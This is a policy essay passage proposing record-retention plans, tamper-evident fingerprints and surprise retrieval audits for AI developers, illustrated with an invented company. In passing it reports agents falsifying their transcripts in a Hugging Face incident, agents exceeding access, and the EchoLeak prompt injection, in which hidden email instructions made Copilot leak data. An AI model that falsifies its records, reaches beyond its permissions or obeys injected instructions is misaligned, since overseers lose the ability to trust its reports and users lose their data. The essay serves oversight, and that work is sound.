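A better test would start with the company's deletion settings. These are usually lines in a configuration file, and version-control systems record when someone changed each line and often why. If a company extended the retention period for test transcripts from 30 days to a year in December 2025, and the engineer's note mentioned SB 53, that would be good evidence that the law led the company to keep records it would otherwise have deleted. An investigator with a subpoena could ask for this history now, before the company replaces the systems that hold it.

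## What would a two-page plan need in order to change what is recorded?

A plan changes what a company keeps only if it leads an engineer to alter a deletion setting. Each entry therefore needs enough detail for the engineer to turn it into a setting, and for an outsider to check later that the setting worked. OpenAI's published framework has no entry of this kind. NSF has replaced its two-page document with a web form, but two pages is still a useful limit because the necessary detail takes little space.

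### A specimen plan

Quillback is a company invented to illustrate such a plan, and the retention periods are plausible guesses, not recommendations. The company trains a frontier model, sells access to it and uses it internally as a coding agent. Its plan adapts the eight sections of NSF's form, which the University of Central Florida lists for its researchers (UCF, 2026). It also adds a trigger, the event that makes the software start recording.

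| Record | Content | Trigger | Store | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run register | One line per job: number, start time, team, model version | Scheduler assigns a computer | Register, with a daily copy to an outside custodian | 10 years |
| Test transcripts | All inputs, reasoning, outputs and tool use, with times; task, settings, score | Test run starts | Test archive, locked | 3 years |
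| Training transcripts | The same, for reinforcement learning attempts | Attempt starts | Training archive, locked | 6 months; 3 years after an alert |
| Internal agent sessions | The same, plus permissions, alerts and staff responses | Session starts | Agent archive, locked | 1 year; 3 years after an alert |
| Model versions | Checkpoint, settings, surrounding software, list of changes | First use by staff or customers | Model vault | 3 years after last use |
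| Customer conversations | Inputs, outputs, tool use, coded user and session numbers | Request arrives | Customer log store | 30 days; 6 months if an agent can spend money |
| Decisions | Approvals, waivers, changes to logging or deletion settings | Manager signs | Decision log, locked | 5 years |

The rest of the plan covers responsibility, access and exceptions. A real plan would give people's names as well as their jobs.

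| Record | Responsible person | Who may read it | Permitted exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run register | Head of infrastructure | Security staff, auditors, investigators | None |
| Test transcripts | Head of testing | Testers, auditors, investigators | Dangerous technical content moves to an offline vault |
| Training transcripts | Head of training | Training staff, auditors, investigators | Storage failures, reported within 7 days |
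| Internal agent sessions | Head of security | Security staff, auditors, investigators | Software removes passwords before storage |
| Model versions | Head of research | Two approved staff acting together; investigators | None |
| Customer conversations | Head of privacy | Named staff with a case number; investigators | Zero data retention; legal deletion requests |
| Decisions | Company secretary | Board, auditors, investigators | Confidential legal advice |

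A locked archive prevents anyone, including administrators, from altering or deleting a file until its retention period ends. Commercial storage services already offer this. Customer conversations stay unlocked because users may have a legal right to have them deleted. Most triggers come at the start of an activity, so a run that crashes still leaves a line in the register and a partial transcript.

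The transcripts have to include what an agent read as well as what people typed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The user didn't have to do anything. A log of only the user's request and Copilot's answer would have shown the leak but not the email that caused it. To judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate, investigators would also need the list of changes to Copilot's defences.

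The plan includes old model versions because investigators may need to test them. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to be able to run every model involved in an incident and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. To do this, they need the surrounding software and exact settings as well as the checkpoint.

Two pages can be enough even for a company with hundreds of internal systems. Quillback's two tables come to about 300 words, which leaves more than half the space for explanations. The plan doesn't need to describe every file format, since engineers can keep those details in a technical annex for inspectors. But a company with several very different products might need a separate plan for each.

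The people who maintain the systems also need to see the plan. UCF warns that NSF's new plans are accessible only on Research.gov, which may make it harder for researchers and data librarians to work on them together. Quillback could avoid a similar problem by putting the relevant plan entry beside each deletion setting in its code, so that an engineer who changes the setting sees the promise that the change would break.

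### A vague entry and a checkable one

Quillback's lawyers might prefer the wording on the left.

| Vague entry | Checkable entry |
|---|---|
| Quillback will retain relevant evaluation logs for an appropriate period. | Quillback will keep the full transcript of every test run that its scheduler starts, including crashed and cancelled runs, in the test archive for three years from the start of the run. |

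Almost any archive would satisfy the vague entry, because Quillback could decide after an incident which logs were relevant and how long was appropriate. Under the checkable entry, an inspector can pick run 48,213 from the register and ask for its transcript. The word "starts" matters because if Quillback promised to keep only every run its scheduler "completes", it could delete the crashed ones.

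A checkable promise can still be useless. Quillback could promise to keep every test score for three years and pass every inspection, even if its engineers would have kept the scores anyway. A regulator could expose such promises by adding a column for current practice. If the entries for "now" and "under this plan" were identical in every row, the plan would be unlikely to add any records.

### What storage would cost

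Suppose Quillback's internal agents produce one million transcripts a day, averaging 200 kilobytes each. That comes to 200 gigabytes a day, or 73 terabytes a year.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard storage in a single region at $0.000027397 per gibibyte per hour, or about 2 cents a month. A gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte, so 73 terabytes is roughly 68,000 gibibytes. Storing a full year of transcripts would cost about $1,360 a month, or $16,300 a year. In archive storage, which suits files that people rarely open, it would cost about $980 a year.

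The bill rises in proportion to the size of the transcripts:

| Average transcript | One year of transcripts | Standard storage, per year | Archive storage, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kilobytes | 7.3 terabytes | $1,600 | $100 |
| 200 kilobytes | 73 terabytes | $16,300 | $980 |
| 2 megabytes | 730 terabytes | $163,000 | $9,800 |
| 20 megabytes | 7,300 terabytes | $1.6 million | $98,000 |

The last row would require a million sessions a day of about 5 million tokens each, which is probably more than most companies handle. Even so, Anthropic would take in the $1.6 million in about 13 minutes at its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate.

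Archive storage has other charges that a careless engineer could overlook. Google Cloud charges 5 cents per 1,000 files written to it, so saving a million files a day would cost $18,250 a year, far more than it would cost to store them. If the software packed 1,000 transcripts into each file, the charge would fall to about $18. Reading a whole year's archive back would cost about $3,400. Google Cloud also charges for at least a year of storage, even if the customer deletes a file sooner.

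These prices may rise, since AI has made storage hardware scarce. Storadera, a small storage company, announced an increase from €7 to €7.95 per terabyte per month from August, after the price of large hard drives had more than tripled in a year (Kannisto 2026, *Storadera Updates S3 Pricing*). 404 Media's *The AI Hard Drive Shortage Is Making It More Expensive and Harder* reports that the Internet Archive and academics are also struggling to find affordable drives. Even if Google Cloud tripled its price and Quillback kept a second copy, the 200-kilobyte archive would cost less than $100,000 a year. Quillback would probably spend more on the engineers who set up the archive and remove passwords from it.

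A larger archive also gives thieves more to steal, and encryption only reduces that risk. Quillback could keep the decryption keys in a separate system, require two people to approve any bulk download, and log every time someone opened a file. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends role-based access controls and a record of who has used the logs. The thief might also be one of Quillback's own agents, so the keys have to be kept where no agent can reach them. For transcripts with instructions for making weapons, the offline vault is worth the inconvenience.

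### Fingerprints that expose changes

An inspector who receives a two-year-old transcript needs to know that nobody has altered it. Software can compute a digital fingerprint of the file, a short string of characters that changes completely if someone changes even a single comma.

Every evening, Quillback sends the day's fingerprints to an outside custodian, such as an auditor, who notes when they arrived. A common method, SHA-256, produces fingerprints of 32 bytes, so a million of them take up 32 megabytes. The custodian never receives the transcripts. When an inspector later asks for a transcript, the inspector's own software recomputes its fingerprint and compares it with the custodian's copy. If the two match, the transcript has not changed since the evening its fingerprint was sent. Quillback should state which method it uses, so that it can switch if cryptographers find a weakness.

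Checking fingerprints is cheap. In an example on AWS's *Amazon S3* pricing page, a customer pays $9.25 to recompute them for a million 2-megabyte files. At the same rates, Quillback could check a year of its internal agent transcripts for about $660.

Someone who guessed the full text of a short conversation could confirm the guess from the conversation's fingerprint. Quillback can prevent this by adding a long random number to each conversation before computing the fingerprint and deleting that number along with the conversation.

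In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) of the software company JFrog propose a more elaborate version for coding agents. Software outside the agent's control would sign a statement listing the sessions that contributed to a piece of code, with a fingerprint of each session's log. They point out that a valid signature doesn't prove that the list is complete or that the logs are true, and it can't stop anyone from deleting a log. They report no results from using the design.

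Fingerprints are useful only if the software computes them before anyone can tamper with the records. Fingerprints of the transcripts that agents falsified in the Hugging Face incident would have certified the false versions. Kainan and Hershman therefore keep both the log store and the signing key where none of the agent's tools can reach them.

Their design also blocks code from going into use if its evidence is missing or altered. Quillback could likewise prevent staff from releasing a model until the test archive matched the register. The release team would then have a more immediate reason to care about crashed runs than a distant audit.

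### Departures and deletion requests

No company will follow its plan perfectly, because disks fail, engineers make mistakes, and customers request deletions that the law requires. Quillback therefore keeps a log of departures from the plan. Within seven days of discovering one, the responsible person writes down which records are missing, why, who approved the deletion if anyone did, and what will change.

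A regulator should be much more lenient about a departure that Quillback reports than about a gap that an inspector discovers. Otherwise, staff would have a reason to leave the log empty. An empty log after a year of heavy computing would be slightly suspicious, because large storage systems do fail.

The log of departures also helps with a privacy objection. Keeping conversations longer exposes users to more harm if the data leaks, and may conflict with their right to have it deleted. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* accepts that collecting less data can make an incident harder to trace. Its guidelines call for a specific purpose, a lawful basis and no more personal data than necessary.

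Quillback's plan mostly favours privacy for ordinary conversations, which it deletes after 30 days. It keeps records longer when an agent could do more damage, for example by making purchases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends storing coded user and session numbers with the logs, so that investigators can follow a session without seeing a name. The paper also recommends storing location data, which Quillback leaves out because few investigations are likely to need it.

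When a user has a right to deletion, Quillback deletes the conversation and records its number, the date and the legal reason in the log of departures. An inspector can then tell a lawful deletion from an unexplained one. Kainan and Hershman similarly note that signed evidence remains after someone deletes or amends the log behind it. That evidence should not contain a summary of the conversation, or the deletion would achieve little.

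A European retention law could resolve some of these conflicts, because European data protection law lets a company refuse a deletion request when EU or national law obliges it to keep the data. A voluntary promise by Quillback or a duty under a US state's law would not be enough. Legislators would still need to decide whether the extra evidence was worth the loss of privacy, which it probably isn't for most ordinary conversations.

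### Surprise retrieval

Inspectors also need to check whether Quillback can produce the records it promised. Several times a year, without warning, an inspector picks 59 entries at random from the custodian's copy of the run register. Quillback then has two working days to supply the transcripts. The inspector checks that each one exists, matches its fingerprint, and makes sense to someone outside the team that produced it.

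If 5% of the promised transcripts are missing, each one the inspector picks at random has a 95% chance of existing. The chance that all 59 exist is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, so the inspector has a 95.2% chance of finding at least one gap. The sample is 59 because with 58 transcripts that chance would be just under 95%.

In general, if a share *p* of the records is missing and the inspector requests *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Smaller gaps require much larger samples:

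| Share missing | Chance that a sample of 59 finds a gap | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95.2% | 59 |
| 1% | 44.7% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5.7% | 2,995 |

A sample of 59 works about as well for 365 million transcripts as for 100,000, because the total hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Four separate inspections in a year would raise the chance of finding a 1% gap to about 91%.

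Auditors already use samples of this kind. The US housing department (HUD, 2011) gives its auditors a sample size of 48 when they can tolerate a 5% exception rate, want 90% confidence, and expect to find no exceptions. The formula above gives 45, so HUD is slightly more cautious.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The inspector chooses at random from every record that the plan covers.
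- Quillback cannot predict the choice or replace a missing transcript after hearing it.
- The inspector recognises a missing or incomplete transcript every time.
- The register lists every run.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, because if Quillback runs a test without entering it in the register, no sample from the register can include it. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, describes the same problem in accounting. An auditor can ask customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's books, but this will not reliably reveal debts that the books leave out.

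Inspectors can partly check the register against records that other people control, such as a cloud provider's bills or a testing contractor's invoices. If Quillback paid for 10 million hours of computing and its register accounts for only 9 million, it needs to explain the other million. This comparison is crude, so a few short runs could easily go unnoticed.

Random samples are also bad at catching someone who deletes only the most embarrassing records. If someone had deleted only the six transcripts of Anthropic's break-ins, out of 141,006, a sample of 59 would have had about a 0.25% chance of including one. Software that compared every line in the register with the archive would find all six gaps, if the register was complete. The sample is then a check that the software's report is accurate and that people can read the transcripts.

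Inspectors may also see trade secrets, such as a model's raw reasoning or the design of a training task. Quillback can require them to read transcripts on its premises and take away only their findings. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators unredacted transcripts. Such access is therefore possible, but OpenAI agreed to it after a crisis. Routine inspections would need firmer rules, including a ban on inspectors going straight to a job at a competitor.

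Once a year, the inspector should also ask Quillback to load an old model and repeat one of its tests. A company can keep a checkpoint for three years and then find it no longer has the software to run it.

### Three designs compared

Nobody has tested these designs against one another on AI developers, so the comparison below uses invented numbers. Suppose Quillback runs 100,000 tests a year, 8,000 of which crash. Before any rule applies, it keeps the transcripts of scored runs for a year and deletes those of crashed runs within a week. It also loses 2,000 transcripts of scored runs to storage faults that nobody notices, so 90,000 transcripts remain at the end of the year.

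| Design | Quillback's response | Transcripts on file | Added records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | It writes down its existing practice | 90,000 | 0 |
| Plan with retrieval tests, narrow promise | It promises only scored runs, then finds and repairs the faults | 92,000 | 2,000 |
| Plan with retrieval tests, broad promise | The regulator insists on crashed runs too | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Fixed legal minimum for all runs, without a plan or tests | It keeps crashed runs, but the faults continue | 98,000 | 8,000 |

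The estimate that a plan alone would add no records may be too low. Quillback's staff might notice the faults while writing the plan, or be surprised that they delete crashed runs. But Quillback, unlike the Massachusetts factories, would save no money by acting on what it found, so a plan alone would probably add only a few records.

Retrieval tests make Quillback keep the records its plan promises, but they don't improve the plan. Whether the plan adds 2,000 records or 10,000 depends on whether a regulator can reject a weak one. If the regulator can't, inspectors might spend years confirming that Quillback kept records it would have kept anyway.

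A fixed legal minimum is stronger on this point because Quillback can't negotiate it. New York's repealed clause on test records set such a minimum, though its wording might not have covered crashed runs. The figure of 98,000 also depends on Quillback obeying the law without anyone checking. And a minimum for test transcripts wouldn't add any records of internal agent sessions, which were just as important in the Hugging Face incident.

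Fixed lists also go out of date quickly. A list written in 2022 might have required developers to keep prompts and answers but missed the tool use that now matters most. Legislators can reduce the problem by describing records by their purpose. A law that covered "everything the model received, produced or did during a test" would still apply when developers invented new tools, though the wording would be less precise and companies would have more room to argue about it. A regulator could also review the list every year.

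Companies may also treat a minimum retention period as a maximum. If the law requires them to keep records for one year, their lawyers may advise deleting everything after that, because old records can help people who sue. The law would still lengthen retention at a company that now keeps transcripts for 30 days, but a company that now keeps them for three years might cut back to one. Legislators should therefore find out how long developers now keep records before choosing the period, and require them to suspend deletion when an incident comes to light.

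The designs can also be combined, as they are in good laboratory practice. A law could set a minimum for the run register and test transcripts, let companies plan for the records that differ most between them, and require retrieval tests for both. In Quillback's case, the law would protect all 100,000 test transcripts, and the company's plan could add agent sessions and old models. This combination would also be the most expensive design to supervise.

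### A trial

A regulator or funder could test much of this in two years with twelve organisations, including frontier developers, smaller AI companies and independent testing groups. Researchers would randomly split them into two groups of six. Both groups would follow the same rules, but one would start six months later.

| Months | Early group | Late group |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Baseline | Baseline |
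| 7–12 | Plan only | No rule |
| 13–18 | Plan with retrieval tests | Plan only |
| 19–24 | Plan with retrieval tests | Plan with retrieval tests |

Researchers would have to take an inventory before the organisations knew what the plan would require. For each kind of record, they would count how many the organisation produced and how many it still had after 30, 90 and 365 days. They would also copy the history of the organisation's deletion settings. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* proposes marking some answers in incident reports as "known", "estimated" or "unknown". The inventory could do the same, and a large number of unknowns would itself be an interesting result.

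The main measure would be the share of runs in the register that had a complete, readable transcript 90 days later. Researchers would examine runs from the first three months of each phase, so that the 90 days ended before the rules changed. They would also need to read the deletion settings, because a 90-day check can't show whether a company has extended its retention period from one year to three.

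Months 7 to 12 would show the effect of having a plan, and months 13 to 18 the effect of adding tests. The staggered start would make it easier to separate these effects from outside events. If another serious incident alarmed the whole industry in month 9, both groups would probably keep more records, and the researchers could still compare them. A lawsuit against one company would be harder to account for, so the researchers should note which companies were under a legal order to preserve evidence.

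Twelve organisations are enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. There are 924 ways to divide twelve organisations into two groups of six, so if the plan had no effect, there would be a one-in-924 chance that every member of the early group improved more than every member of the late group. If the two groups' results overlapped heavily, the researchers could not tell a modest benefit from chance. They could get more data by starting different teams within each company at different times, as long as those teams didn't share storage settings.

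Measuring records could also change behaviour, because a company that expects researchers to count its transcripts may stop deleting them even without a rule. The researchers should therefore use the same automated count in both groups from the start and promise not to penalise anyone for the results. If the count alone led both groups to improve, the trial would underestimate the plan's effect, but regulators would learn that a simple count is useful.

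Finally, researchers should test whether the extra records help anyone. With the company's permission, they could stage harmless incidents, such as an agent copying a dummy file it wasn't allowed to open. Ninety days later, investigators who didn't know the details would try to work out which agent did it, when, and what it had read beforehand. If a company had doubled its archive and the investigators still couldn't answer those questions, the new records would be the wrong ones.
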